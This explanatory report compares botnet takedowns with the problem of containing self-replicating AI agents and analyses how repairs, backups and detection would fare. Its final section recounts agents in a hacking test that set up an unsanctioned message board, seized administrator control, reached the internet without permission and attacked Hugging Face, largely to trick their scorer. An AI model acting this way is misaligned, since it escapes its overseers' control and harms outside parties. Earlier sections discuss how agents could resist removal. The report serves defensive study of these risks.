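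In a *peer-to-peer* botnet, each bot keeps a list of other bots and they pass instructions to one another, so there is no central server to seize. But in *SoK*, a 2013 study of every peer-to-peer botnet then active, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues identified two weaknesses they all share. The bots have to cooperate, and they can't reliably check who they are cooperating with, because that would take a central authority. Defenders can therefore pose as bots, get onto the other bots' lists and replace the genuine entries with sinkholes, until the infected devices can no longer reach each other.

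Defenders usually can't order the bots to delete themselves. All the botnets active at the time of the study used digital signatures, so the bots obeyed only their operator. Some also had a backup, such as a list of emergency domain names, which could restore the operator's control after an initially successful attack on the botnet.

Some of the botnets were much harder to disrupt than others. Sality's bots scored each contact's reputation, which made it hard for impostors to displace old contacts. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived families, even though it was fairly easy to sinkhole in principle. A botnet may therefore last a long time only because nobody has seriously tried to stop it.

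A botnet's size is also easy to misjudge. When the researchers asked Sality's bots for their lists of contacts, they found 22,351 internet addresses in a day on the larger of its two networks. When they joined the network and waited for bots to contact them, they found 912,090. Most of the infected machines were behind home routers or firewalls, where outsiders couldn't reach them. But counting addresses can also overstate the size, because many internet providers keep changing their customers' addresses. In another botnet, they counted about 193,000 addresses in a day but only about 140,000 machines.

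Most botnets are easier to take down than peer-to-peer ones. In *Beheading Hydras*, Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013) examined 45 active botnets and concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of them entirely by taking away their domain names.

### Conficker: a worm that outlived its operators' control

Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers, appeared in November 2008. Microsoft had already released a fix for the flaw the worm used, but a third of computers still lacked it in January 2009. Every day, the infected computers calculated a new list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them. Defenders had to block all 250, because the operators could send new instructions by registering any one of them.

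In late January 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organizations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group to block the domain names the botnet used for updates. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that the group mostly succeeded but made two small errors in March. The operators used those errors to update part of the botnet to a version that calculated 50,000 names a day, with more than a hundred different endings, and could also pass updates from one computer to another. If one block in 10,000 had failed, the group would have missed five names every day.

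In April, the operators used the updated computers to sell fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and close to a million people bought it. In 2011, the FBI and police in several other countries arrested some of the people involved.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, reviews the effort against the Conficker worm. Nearly everyone interviewed for it thought the working group had kept the worm's authors from using the botnet, according to Chapman's *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers* (2011). The working group's biggest failure was in cleaning the computers, more than five million of which were still infected. iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* also lists the failure to identify the worm's author as an important shortcoming.

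The worm also kept spreading after its operators lost control, because it didn't need instructions to infect another computer. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after the working group formed. Asghari and colleagues think they peaked because the worm had run out of vulnerable computers.

In sinkhole records from 62 countries, the number of infections fell by 37% a year in the median country, about 23% in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million computers were still infected six years after the defenders had cut off the operators. At the median rate, the number halves about every 18 months, so a million infections would take about 15 years to fall to a thousand.

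Several countries had set up national centers to help internet providers warn customers and clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on the rate of decline. Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer had an operator and seemed harmless. But its presence showed that a computer was open to other malware. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a much more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's records. (When the researchers compared the two lists day by day, to allow for changing addresses, the overlap was 6%.)

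The infected computers often belonged to people who were hard to help. Two North American internet providers said that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others soon got infected again. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, which suggests its victims were slower than average to replace their computers.

Countries with more unlicensed software had much higher infection peaks, probably because people with pirated copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates. The researchers therefore consider automatic updates one of the strongest defenses available. They also point to Finland, which has had a system for notifying victims since 2005 and has kept infection rates consistently low.

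### GameOver Zeus and Sality: turning peer lists against a botnet

GameOver Zeus, the peer-to-peer version of an older program for stealing bank passwords, appeared in September 2011. By 2014, it had infected an estimated 500,000 to one million computers. In June 2014, the FBI, police from more than ten countries and several security companies took action against it.

The defenders had to disable several things at once. CrowdStrike describes how they spread a false list of contacts through the botnet, which pushed the infected computers toward a sinkhole. They also took over the domain names that the computers would have used as a backup, and disrupted the operator's servers so that he couldn't regain control in the first few hours.

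The US Justice Department reported in July that all or nearly all of the active infected computers had lost contact with the criminals, and that the number of infections had fallen by 31%. The same month, researchers found a new version that had dropped the peer-to-peer network and relied instead on domain names it calculated. US prosecutors had charged the alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, but couldn't arrest him because he was in Russia. Asghari and colleagues describe the operation as more of a tug of war than a definitive takedown. Over six weeks at the end of 2014, the sinkhole still received messages from close to 1.9 million addresses. There would have been far fewer infected computers than addresses, but people had clearly not cleaned them all.

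Sality lasted much longer. It appeared in 2003, became a peer-to-peer botnet in 2008, and kept working until 31 August 2026. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how the company and its partners cut it off. Every 40 minutes, Sality's bots checked whether their contacts were still online and gradually dropped the ones that didn't answer. The defenders made the bots drop their genuine contacts and replaced those contacts with sinkholes.

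According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, American authorities seized domains linked to Sality, while authorities in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against other Sality-linked domains in Europe. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, reports that the takedown was the culmination of police work going back to 2017.

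CrowdStrike concludes that peer-to-peer design doesn't make a botnet invincible. That seems right, though the company is describing its own success. The technique used against Sality was similar to the one defenders had used against GameOver Zeus 12 years earlier, so Sality's survival in the meantime may have depended partly on how much effort anyone put into stopping it.

Sality had also lost most of its machines before the operation. CrowdStrike counted just over 15,000, while Europol estimates a peak of up to a million, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). Europol also linked more than 11 million addresses to the botnet over its lifetime, which is probably where Kapko got the figure of 11 million infected devices.

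The operator has lost control, but the malware is still active on the infected computers, so "dismantled" overstates the result. Blocking the operator's instructions doesn't stop Sality from spreading, because it attaches itself to other programs, which can carry it to new computers on USB drives and shared folders.

### Emotet and Kelihos: people who rebuilt

Emotet spread mainly through email, and its operators sold access to infected computers to other criminals. In January 2021, authorities took control of several hundred servers in a coordinated operation. ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet* reports that Britain's National Crime Agency had spent nearly two years helping map those servers and that the operation included searches of properties in Ukraine.

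The authorities also tried to clean the infected computers. They sent information about victims to computer emergency response teams around the world, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*. In April 2021, police used the botnet's own update system to remove the malware from computers that were still connected.

Emotet was back by November, after the operators of TrickBot, another criminal botnet, started installing a new version of it on computers they already controlled. Its return didn't depend on any copy the police had missed, because people still had the code and had partners with a supply of infected computers.

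Kelihos, a botnet whose first version sent about four billion spam messages a day, also returned after takedowns. Defenders sinkholed that version in September 2011 and the next in March 2012, but a third was running by November 2012. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* identifies the main person behind it as Pyotr Levashov, who had also been behind two earlier botnets, Storm and Waledac. He had the skills and motive to replace each botnet that stopped working. This cycle ended only in 2017, when police arrested him and defenders cut off the botnet he was running.

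Nadji and colleagues studied the 2011 Kelihos takedown and two others by measuring how often computers looked up particular domain names. For each takedown, they compared look-ups of the names defenders had seized with look-ups of other names that seemed to belong to the same criminals. If related names that malware was known to use received many more look-ups than the seized names, the defenders had probably missed a large part of the botnet.

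In the operation against Kelihos, names linked to malware received 0.91 times as many look-ups as the seized names, so the operation had missed little. The ratio was 0.98 for an operation against a Zeus botnet in March 2012, but a wider set of names with bad reputations received almost four times as many look-ups as the seized names, and the operation interfered with another group's sinkhole. An operation in September 2012 targeted 3322.org, a service that hosted many malicious names. The ratio for names linked to malware was 13.8, which suggests that the defenders left most of the criminals' infrastructure untouched.

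The Kelihos takedown did well on this measure, but the botnet still came back because the malware had a peer-to-peer backup and its operator soon released new versions. The measure is also limited because the look-ups came from one large North American internet provider, and a look-up isn't the same as an infected device.

Criminals have found other ways to recover. After the hosting company McColo lost its internet connections, spam fell by about two thirds, then returned to normal as the botnets moved to other hosts. The operators of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 computers, bribed a domain registrar to return their domain names. Glassworm, a botnet that targeted software developers, had four separate channels for receiving instructions. According to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm*, one used messages in a public cryptocurrency ledger, which nobody can take offline by ordinary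 means. In May 2026, defenders had to disrupt all four channels together.

### Mozi: spreading with nobody in charge

An autonomous agent would have no operator like Levashov. Mozi is the closest botnet to that situation. It appeared in September 2019 and infected routers, video recorders and other connected devices. Each infected device carried a copy of the malware and could pass it on, so Mozi needed no central server to spread. One study counted up to 1.5 million infected devices over the botnet's lifetime.

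In late 2023, someone sent devices infected with Mozi an update that replaced the malware with a harmless program. Nobody has established who did it, though the main suspects are Mozi's creators and the Chinese authorities. Many people thought the botnet was finished.

*MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) measured what was left of the botnet in 2025 and found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day. Earlier studies had found between 10,000 and 20,000 a day in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022, so the shutdown seems to have had little lasting effect on the number of infections, although the studies may not have counted in the same way. Nobody appeared to be running the botnet. It received no new instructions or versions of the malware, and the newest flaw it exploited dated from 2022.

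Individual infections were surprisingly short. They lasted about 49 hours on average, and half lasted less than 10.5 hours. The total stayed level only because thousands of new infections replaced the old ones every day, so each infection led to about one more on average. Some of the new infections were probably on the same devices, after someone had restarted or cleaned them.

Newly connected outdated devices may also keep Mozi going. The number of addresses spreading it on one Pakistani internet provider's network jumped from 4 to 1,014 after early September 2025. The malware hadn't changed, so the researchers suspect someone connected a batch of outdated devices.

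Eighty-three devices, only 0.02% of the network, stayed active throughout the measurement period, and 71% of the other devices had at least one of them on their lists. Removing the best-connected devices could badly disrupt communication within the botnet, but it might not end the infections, since each device can spread the malware by itself.

Mozi is good evidence that self-spreading software can survive for years without an operator, and that it can do so without growing. As far as the researchers could tell, the software did little except look for more devices to infect, and the number of infected devices stayed roughly the same. Mohammed and colleagues warn that its creators could still revive it, because the devices continue to follow their old instructions.

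### Kimwolf: the devices are still there for the next botnet

Kimwolf is a botnet of about two million devices, mostly television boxes. Its operators used an existing botnet, Aisuru, to start it in October 2025. The news site Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Kimwolf could infect devices behind a home router, and many owners would have assumed these were protected. On 2 January 2026, the security company Synthient disclosed the flaw that had let Kimwolf spread so quickly. The disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but other criminals copied the method and began competing for the same devices.

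On 19 March, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the Kimwolf, Aisuru, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. The four had infected more than three million devices in total, according to SecurityWeek's *Aisuru and Kimwolf DDoS Botnets Disrupted in International Operation* (2026). Criminals had used the botnets to knock websites and networks offline by flooding them with traffic. Court documents cited by Akamai, an internet company that helped with the operation, allege that Kimwolf alone had issued more than 25,000 attack commands.

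The Justice Department said that a court had authorized the disruption of the botnets' command infrastructure (Paganini, 2026, *Global law enforcement operation targets AISURU, Kimwolf, JackSkid botnet operators*). American investigators used seizure warrants for the parts registered in the United States (SecurityBrief UK, 2026, *US-led raid disrupts record DDoS botnets worldwide*). In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man whom they suspect of building and running Kimwolf, and he faces charges in Canada and the United States (Krebs on Security, 2026).

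Authorities acted quickly by historical standards, disrupting the botnet about five months after it appeared and arresting a suspect two months later. But taking over command servers doesn't repair the devices, and many other criminals want them. On 2 July, the FBI seized hundreds of domains connected with Popa, a botnet of at least two million devices that included smart TVs and streaming boxes. *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (Krebs, 2026) reports that several security companies had linked Popa to NetNut, a business that rented out people's home internet connections. Even after a successful takedown, many such devices would still be vulnerable to an AI agent small enough to run on them.

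### The results side by side

| Botnet | Operator's control | Infected devices | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Mostly lost in 2009, with two lapses in March | Nearly a million infected six years later | No operator regained it, but it spread until about the end of 2010 |
| GameOver Zeus | Lost in June 2014 | 31% fewer by July 2014 | New version in July 2014 |
| Emotet | Lost in January 2021 | Police removed the malware from connected computers in April 2021 | Criminals rebuilt it in November 2021 |
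| Mozi | No sign of an operator since late 2023 | About 12,500 infected hosts a day in 2025 | Still spreading without an operator |
| Kimwolf | Disrupted in March 2026 | The operation targeted command servers, not the devices | Copycats compete for the same devices |
| Sality | Lost in August 2026 | Malware still active on over 15,000 computers | Too early to tell |

### Where an AI agent would be harder to remove

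Most of these successes came from cutting infected devices off from the person controlling them. An AI agent that carries its own model would have no such person. Defenders could still disrupt communication between its copies, which would stop them from sharing discoveries, but each copy could keep working alone. Arrests would help only if a human was supporting the agent.

An agent could also do some of the work Levashov did. If surviving copies could work out why the others had disappeared and try something else, defenders would face thousands of potential rebuilders instead of one.

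Adaptation would also weaken some of the defenders' best techniques. CrowdStrike exploited the fact that Sality's operator could not fix how the bots communicated. Because the malware spread by attaching itself to other programs, a new version would have had to compete with the old one for files. The bots therefore behaved in 2026 much as they had 20 years earlier, and every weakness was permanent. An agent that could rewrite its own software might fix a weakness within weeks, but no agent has yet shown that it can keep doing so against defenders.

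### Where an AI agent would be easier to remove

Ordinary malware needs very little from a machine. Mozi can run on a router, and Conficker survived on old Windows computers that their owners were slow to replace. Most of these devices would be of little use to an agent that carries its own model.

The cost of compute also makes survival harder for an AI agent. CrowdStrike estimates that Sality's main scheme, which swapped in a different address when a victim copied a cryptocurrency address to make a payment, brought in at least $150,000 over about eight years, or just under $19,000 a year. Renting one H100 processor for a year at $2 an hour costs about $17,500. The scheme supported a human criminal with low expenses, but it would barely have paid for one processor, and a single copy of a large open-weight model may need eight. Sality's operator made little effort and had other sources of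 income, so a capable agent might earn far more, but it would need to do so just to keep running.

Agents that depend on a hosted model are more like the 42 botnets that defenders could probably disable through domain names, but the model provider takes the place of the command server. If an agent's copies share a few captured processors, as the Toronto worm's would outside the laboratory, defenders could start with those machines, as CrowdStrike did with the publicly reachable computers that connected Sality's network.

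The lack of a human operator may also help defenders. Emotet and Kelihos came back because people rebuilt them. Mozi and Conficker had nobody to rebuild them, and neither became more dangerous after losing its operator. If current agents are poor at repairing their own software, an abandoned population of them might decline in the same way.

That advantage would disappear if people wanted the agent back. Emotet could return without any surviving copies because criminals had kept the code. An agent built from an open-weight model and a public scaffold would be even easier to restart, since anyone could download the parts again. Defenders might therefore have to contain the same agent repeatedly, even if they deleted every running copy each time.

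The record may also understate what determined defenders could do. Internet providers had little reason to spend money cleaning up Conficker once it seemed harmless, and Sality was a minor nuisance for years. Governments and companies would probably work harder to remove a self-replicating AI. But computer owners who ignore repeated warnings would still be difficult to reach.

### The case that would be most informative

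An abandoned agent would be the best test of the comparison with botnets. Suppose criminals release a self-replicating agent that carries an open-weight model, and police arrest them a few weeks later. Defenders then block any channel the criminals' associates could use to send instructions, but copies of the agent remain on machines around the world.

Researchers would need to follow those copies for at least a year, counting both the infected machines and the copies whose model still ran. They would need to identify individual machines, because counting IP addresses could greatly overstate or understate the population. They would also need to look for signs that a human was repairing the agent or paying for its compute.

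Mozi is a useful baseline for an abandoned AI agent. About two years after its shutdown, it was still using old flaws, and its numbers were roughly level. If an abandoned agent started using flaws that became public after the arrests, and the number of working copies rose, it would have done something that no botnet in this record did without human help, which would be strong evidence for the pessimists. If the working copies fell by about 37% a year, as Conficker infections did in the median country, the agent would be a nuisance for a decade or more. If nearly all of them stopped within a few weeks, because people noticed the unexplained processor use or because the agent couldn't pay its bills, its need for compute would have mattered more than its ability to adapt.

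## Whether self-repair and backups preserve unwanted software or remove it

Botnet takedowns rarely clean the infected devices, so owners and internet providers still have to. They mostly use the same features that keep ordinary services running. They restart a machine, reset it, reinstall its software or restore a backup. Each of these returns the machine to a state that someone chose earlier.

If the saved state dates from before the intruder arrived, the repair removes the intruder. If the intruder has already gotten into the backup, the instruction that determines what should run, or the system image (a stored copy of a whole system used to set up machines), the repair brings it back, as with the tampered website template. Even a saved state without the intruder can contain the flaw that let it in. A factory reset, for instance, restores the factory password.

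Some repairs also go deeper than others. (Firmware, in this table, is the built-in software that starts a machine before its operating system loads.)

| Repair | What it replaces | What it doesn't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | The contents of memory | Altered files, settings and firmware, and the original flaw |
| Factory reset | Settings and most added files | Flaws in the manufacturer's software, and weak factory passwords |
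| Reinstalling the operating system | The system's own files | Altered firmware, and anything harmful that the owner copies back |
| Replacing the machine | Everything on it | Stolen passwords, and anything harmful that the owner copies back |

### Mirai: easy to remove, quick to return

The Mirai malware infected routers, cameras and video recorders, at first by trying common factory passwords. In late 2016, criminals used the infected devices to knock major websites offline. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) found that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. Restarting a device removed the malware, because it ran only in memory, but the botnet still stayed at 200,000 to 300,000 devices for weeks and briefly reached 600,000.

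In a laboratory test for *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) infected seven devices with Mirai and restarted them, which stopped the malware on all seven. (Its file was still in one device's storage, but nothing started it again.) When they reconnected the devices to the internet, six caught Mirai again, after average times ranging from less than two minutes for a router to 47 minutes for a storage device. The seventh, a camera, was still clean after 48 hours.

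Even at 47 minutes, a device whose owner restarted it every day would be infected about 97% of the time.

Real customers did much better than the laboratory devices. The researchers worked with a European internet provider and randomly assigned infected customers to quarantine, an email or no notice. Quarantine blocked most of a customer's internet access and showed them cleaning instructions. After two weeks, 92% of the quarantined customers were clean, compared with 77% of those who got an email and 74% of those who got no notice. Each group had only about 40 people, but the difference between quarantine and no notice was statistically significant, while email had no measurable effect.

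Restarts probably explain why so many infections disappeared without any notice, but not why so few came back. In an earlier group of 97 quarantined customers, only five had another infection in the next five months, and Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation. Some people had unplugged the device. Of 60 customers who remembered reading a notice, 22 said they had disconnected something, and one claimed to have thrown it away. But most devices in the group that got no notice also stayed clean for at least three more weeks. The laboratory times therefore seem to overstate how quickly malware returns to an ordinary home.

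People are better at getting rid of malware than at fixing the flaw that let it in. *Am I Infected?* (2025) describes a service that checks people's home devices for both. Of 67 infected users who checked again at least a day later, 88% were clean. Of 151 users who checked again after learning of a vulnerability, only 50% had fixed even one. The 88% may be too high, because most infected users didn't return for that later check, and those who did were probably more careful than average. The 50% may be too low, because the service kept flagging some passwords after users had changed them.

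If each cleaning permanently protected half of the devices that were still vulnerable, five rounds would leave about 3% vulnerable. But owners who ignored the flaw the first time are likely to ignore it again.

Companies that could change many devices at once had more effect. After a version of Mirai spread through home routers in November 2016, Deutsche Telekom soon fixed its customers' devices, and Antonakakis and colleagues think this best explains the decline in infections that followed. On one Colombian network, the number of infected devices fell by 98.5% in five months, which suggests the operator did something similar. By the end of February 2017, about 100,000 infections remained worldwide. But nearly ten years after Mirai's code leaked, its descendants still infect the same kinds of devices in largely the same way, according to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*.

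Restarts would be a bigger problem for an AI model split across 15 television boxes, like the one in Anthropic's experiment. If each box restarted once a month on average, one of the 15 would restart about every two days, and that copy of the model would stop until the box was working again. Each box would probably keep its share of the model in storage because the files are so large, and a restart doesn't clear storage. If the boxes held the model only in memory, a restarted box would need its share sent again, which is nearly a gigabyte for a compressed model with 26 billion parameters.

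### VPNFilter, QSnatch and LoJax: malware that survived repairs

The VPNFilter malware infected more than 500,000 routers and storage devices in at least 54 countries. According to the security research group Cisco Talos, part of it was in memory and part was in storage. Restarting a device cleared only the part in memory, and the part in storage then tried to contact the attackers' servers.

In May 2018, the FBI asked people to restart their home routers and storage devices to disrupt malware (Krebs on Security, 2018). Restarting alone would have achieved little, but the FBI had also led an operation to seize the attackers' command servers. After a restart, the part of the malware saved in storage tried to get instructions from those servers but received none. To remove it completely, owners had to reset the device to its factory settings and then install the latest updates.

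Many owners evidently didn't. Trend Micro, another security company, reports that more than 14,000 infected networks contacted the defenders' sinkhole in its first two months, and 5,447 were still doing so more than two years later. If the drop took two and a half years, the number fell by about a third a year, close to the rate for Conficker. Some owners couldn't have installed an update, because their internet provider had supplied the router and they had no login for it.

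Trend Micro's conclusion that these router infections end only when somebody replaces the router is too strong. The company also mentions manufacturers that published fixes, and its count can't distinguish cleaned routers from discarded ones.

QSnatch, which infects storage devices made by QNAP, also survives restarts. *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me* (Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues, 2022) compared 760 infected customers of a Dutch internet provider. QSnatch infections lasted five times as long as Mirai infections on average, and three times as long as infections on Windows computers. After 180 days, 30% of the QSnatch infections remained.

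QNAP's instructions for removing QSnatch listed 84 separate actions. The internet provider cut them to nine steps, but customers still had to do more than restart the device. QSnatch interfered with the device's own updates, so the provider told customers to download the new software onto another computer and install it by hand. The customers the researchers interviewed didn't find this very difficult, but most had strong technical skills and more than half worked in IT.

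The official advice on VPNFilter was a single step that almost anyone could follow, but it left part of the malware in place. QNAP's advice was much more complete, but it listed 84 actions, which far fewer people are likely to finish. An AI agent on household devices would present the same choice. Judging by the VPNFilter response, a reasonable approach would be to ask the public to take one simple step and have someone else cut off the remaining software from its instructions. That might not work against an agent that runs its own model and needs no instructions.

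LoJax survived even more thorough repairs because it was in the firmware. ESET's *LoJax* (2018) says that malware of this kind can survive a new operating system and even a new hard disk. LoJax was the first such malware caught in a real attack. The attackers used it against a few government organizations in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe, so the case shows what skilled spies could do to selected targets. It is weak evidence about software that spreads to thousands of different machines. Firmware chips typically hold only tens of megabytes, and an agent that carried its own model would need hundreds of times as much space, so it would lose its weights when the disk was replaced.

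### WannaCry: dormant while one address works

On May 12, 2017, WannaCry spread around the world, encrypting people's files and demanding payment. Two months earlier, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that WannaCry used. The British researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that the malware tried to contact a domain name nobody owned, and promptly registered it. eSecurity Planet's *WannaCry Ransomware Lives On Despite Kill Switch, Microsoft Patches* explains that WannaCry exited if it reached that domain, so it stopped infecting new systems.

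Registering the domain didn't remove the malware from anyone's computer. PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there’s an internet outage* quotes Jamie Hankins of the security company Kryptos Logic, who later counted 220,648 internet addresses contacting the domain in one day and almost 640,000 in a week. Part of the difference may come from computers whose addresses changed, and Hankins warned that the figures weren't completely accurate.

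People also modified WannaCry. Sophos' *The WannaCry hangover* reports that modified versions were still causing trouble in 2019, and Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock* reports that WannaCry was affecting thousands of computers that year. Detections were still common in 2022, and criminals had made versions without the off switch, according to ITPro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on*.

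The internet's resilience helps defenders here. Cloudflare, a company that keeps websites online, hosts the kill-switch domain, and every unmodified copy of WannaCry stays dormant as long as it can reach that domain. An outage could set those copies off again. If defenders ever control an AI agent through a similar switch, cutting off a region's internet access might do more harm than good.

Defenders can't count on finding a kill switch, though. WannaCry's may have been a mistake by its developers, and once it was public, other criminals could simply remove it. An agent that could edit its own scaffold might remove a switch itself.

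### Maersk: recovery from a copy that was switched off

NotPetya reached its victims through software updates, which normally repair programs. In June 2017, attackers took over the update system of an accounting package that was standard for companies doing business in Ukraine. Customers' computers were set up to accept updates from the supplier, so they installed the attackers' malware.

Maersk, the Danish shipping group, lost most of its network within an hour, according to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. Only eight of 3,492 computers in Copenhagen still worked, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). Microsoft could break the encryption, but only one machine at a time, which was far too slow.

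The company's online backups were gone too. Its most serious loss was the directory that determines who can log in to which systems, because rebuilt computers couldn't work together properly without it. One copy survived on a server that was offline during the attack. BTW Media cites a journalist's detailed reconstruction that places that server in Ghana, though it notes that this isn't an official forensic finding. But two people who have led Maersk's security say it was in Lagos, Nigeria, where the power was off.

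With that copy, Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications in ten days. A former security chief told Infosecurity Magazine that the power cut had saved up to four weeks, but that full recovery still took three months. Maersk reported a loss of $250 million to $300 million, but the security chief put the cost at $700 million.

Maersk could recover from NotPetya only because a chance failure had left one copy of its directory offline. To prevent recovery, the malware had to destroy every copy, which is Baran's *n*-of-*n* problem. Backups that are always connected protect a company against a broken disk, but malware that can reach one of them can often reach them all. If a company has 50 copies of its directory and each is offline 2% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is offline during an attack is about 64%. Keeping a single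 copy disconnected on purpose is cheaper and much more reliable.

A spreading agent could survive a cleanup through the same kind of luck. If someone switches off an infected server before the cleanup and turns it back on a month later, the agent may come back with it. To prevent this, responders would have to know that the server existed and check it before anyone reconnected it.

NotPetya also shows only part of what an agent would do to backups. It destroyed data, so Maersk knew within minutes that something was wrong and that any surviving copy was valuable. An agent that quietly kept running would not destroy data, and ordinary backup software might save the agent's files every night along with everything else.

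### Rebuilding after an attack by AI agents

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a company rebuilding cloud systems after AI agents broke in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt machines, canceled the stolen credentials, closed the flaw that had let the agents in, and began replacing other credentials as a precaution.

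The company then checked its container images, the packages from which its clusters start new copies of software, and found that nobody had tampered with them. Without that check, it would have had little assurance that rebuilding had removed the intruder, because one altered image could have put the intruder back on every new machine.

Responders also had to find out what the agents had touched, so they used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions, identify the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried commercial models, but these blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The responders then switched to GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

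The agents themselves worked from many short-lived sandboxes. Each new sandbox started from scratch, but the agents rebuilt their tools and continued. Deleting a sandbox didn't delete the agent, because its model was on OpenAI's servers. Disposable sandboxes did stop the attack in the AgentWorm experiment described earlier, because the harmful instructions were saved inside the sandbox and were deleted with it.

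Hugging Face's rebuilding seems to have worked, and nobody has reported that the agents returned to the rebuilt machines. But the company published its account the same week it detected the attack, which is early to conclude that the agents were gone. OpenAI could also stop the models behind the agents, so the rebuilt systems may never have faced a determined attempt to get back in. The case is good evidence that a competent company can clean up after AI agents, but weak evidence about agents that carry their own model weights and are still running elsewhere.

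### Why backups, passwords and fixes have to come together

Suppose an agent gets into a company's network on March 1 and nobody notices until April 20. If the company keeps daily backups for 30 days, the oldest is from March 21, and every backup may contain the agent. If it keeps them for 90 days, it can restore the backup from February 28, before the agent arrived.

The February backup is clean but seven weeks out of date. It lacks every security fix released since then, including any for the flaw that the agent used. It also accepts the old passwords, which the agent has had seven weeks to collect. If the company restores this backup and reconnects its machines, a copy of the agent elsewhere can use the same flaw or log in with those passwords.

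If the company only fixes the flaw or only changes the passwords, the agent can still return by the other route. If it does both but restores an April backup, the restored machines will already contain the agent. The order also matters. New passwords are of little use if someone types them into a machine the agent still controls. The company should install fixes before reconnecting a machine to the internet, since the router in the laboratory caught Mirai again in less than two minutes, which may not be long enough to download an update.

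The company will also want to recover the seven weeks of missing work. It can reinstall programs from a trusted source, but only the later backups have the recent documents, and an agent that consists mainly of text files might be among those documents. Antivirus software recognizes many harmful programs, but a page of instructions to an AI model looks much like any other page, so someone would have to check which restored files an AI agent could read and act on.

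### Who controls the saved state

In a well-run cloud, the company controls the saved state and can keep its images and at least one backup where nothing on the working machines can alter them. It can also fix an image once and rebuild a thousand machines from it, which removes a flaw much faster than persuading a thousand households to update their routers. An agent with administrator rights could likewise change an image once and spread the change to every machine rebuilt from it.

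Households are in a weaker position. Resetting a cheap television box restores software that the manufacturer may never update, so the box goes back online with the same flaws. Its owner can prevent reinfection only by keeping it offline or throwing it away. Self-repair helps least on devices like these, which are also where a small replicating agent would most likely run.

No published test has let defenders repair machines while a self-replicating AI agent was trying to keep control of them, so it is unknown how long a restored machine would stay clean, with or without the relevant fix. Mirai reinfected devices within minutes in a laboratory full of vulnerable devices, but 95% of one group of real customers had no reinfection for five months.

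It is also unknown whether an agent would get into images and backups without being told to. Models in the Shanghai study tried to start extra copies, and copies of that kind disappear when the cluster's owner deletes them. An agent that altered the template would be much harder to remove. A test could check for this by comparing the stored images and backups before and after the agent runs.

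## Whether a spreading agent would be found

Every step in containing an agent depends on someone noticing it. The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how long that takes, because the companies and several outside researchers have published detailed dates.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spend six days at its offices examining the attack on Hugging Face. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers June 26 to July 13, but almost all the records they read date from July 7 or later.

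The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which some tasks were accidentally impossible. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task started the unsanctioned message board, using a system that supplied software to the agents. About 1,200 agents joined the board. The roughly 700 that took part in the attack mostly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

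The first signs of trouble came much earlier. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

- **Around May 26:** An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and a message board but advised that the test didn't have to stop.
- **July 5:** After heavy use by agents crashed the software system, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on July 7.
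- **July 8:** Agents reached the internet again.
- **July 11–13:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced the break-in.
- **July 19:** Another alarm went off at OpenAI, and staff began stopping the test less than six hours later.
- **July 20:** OpenAI realized that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI's staff had noticed rogue activity three times before the attack. They didn't understand how serious it was, and the company says the leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet know what the message board meant. On June 27, the alarm worked and people decided to let the test continue, so a better alarm would not have helped much.

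Hugging Face discovered the break-in with its own software, which uses a language model to sort through security alerts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The attack was probably weakening by then. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, and its researchers don't know why so many stopped at once.

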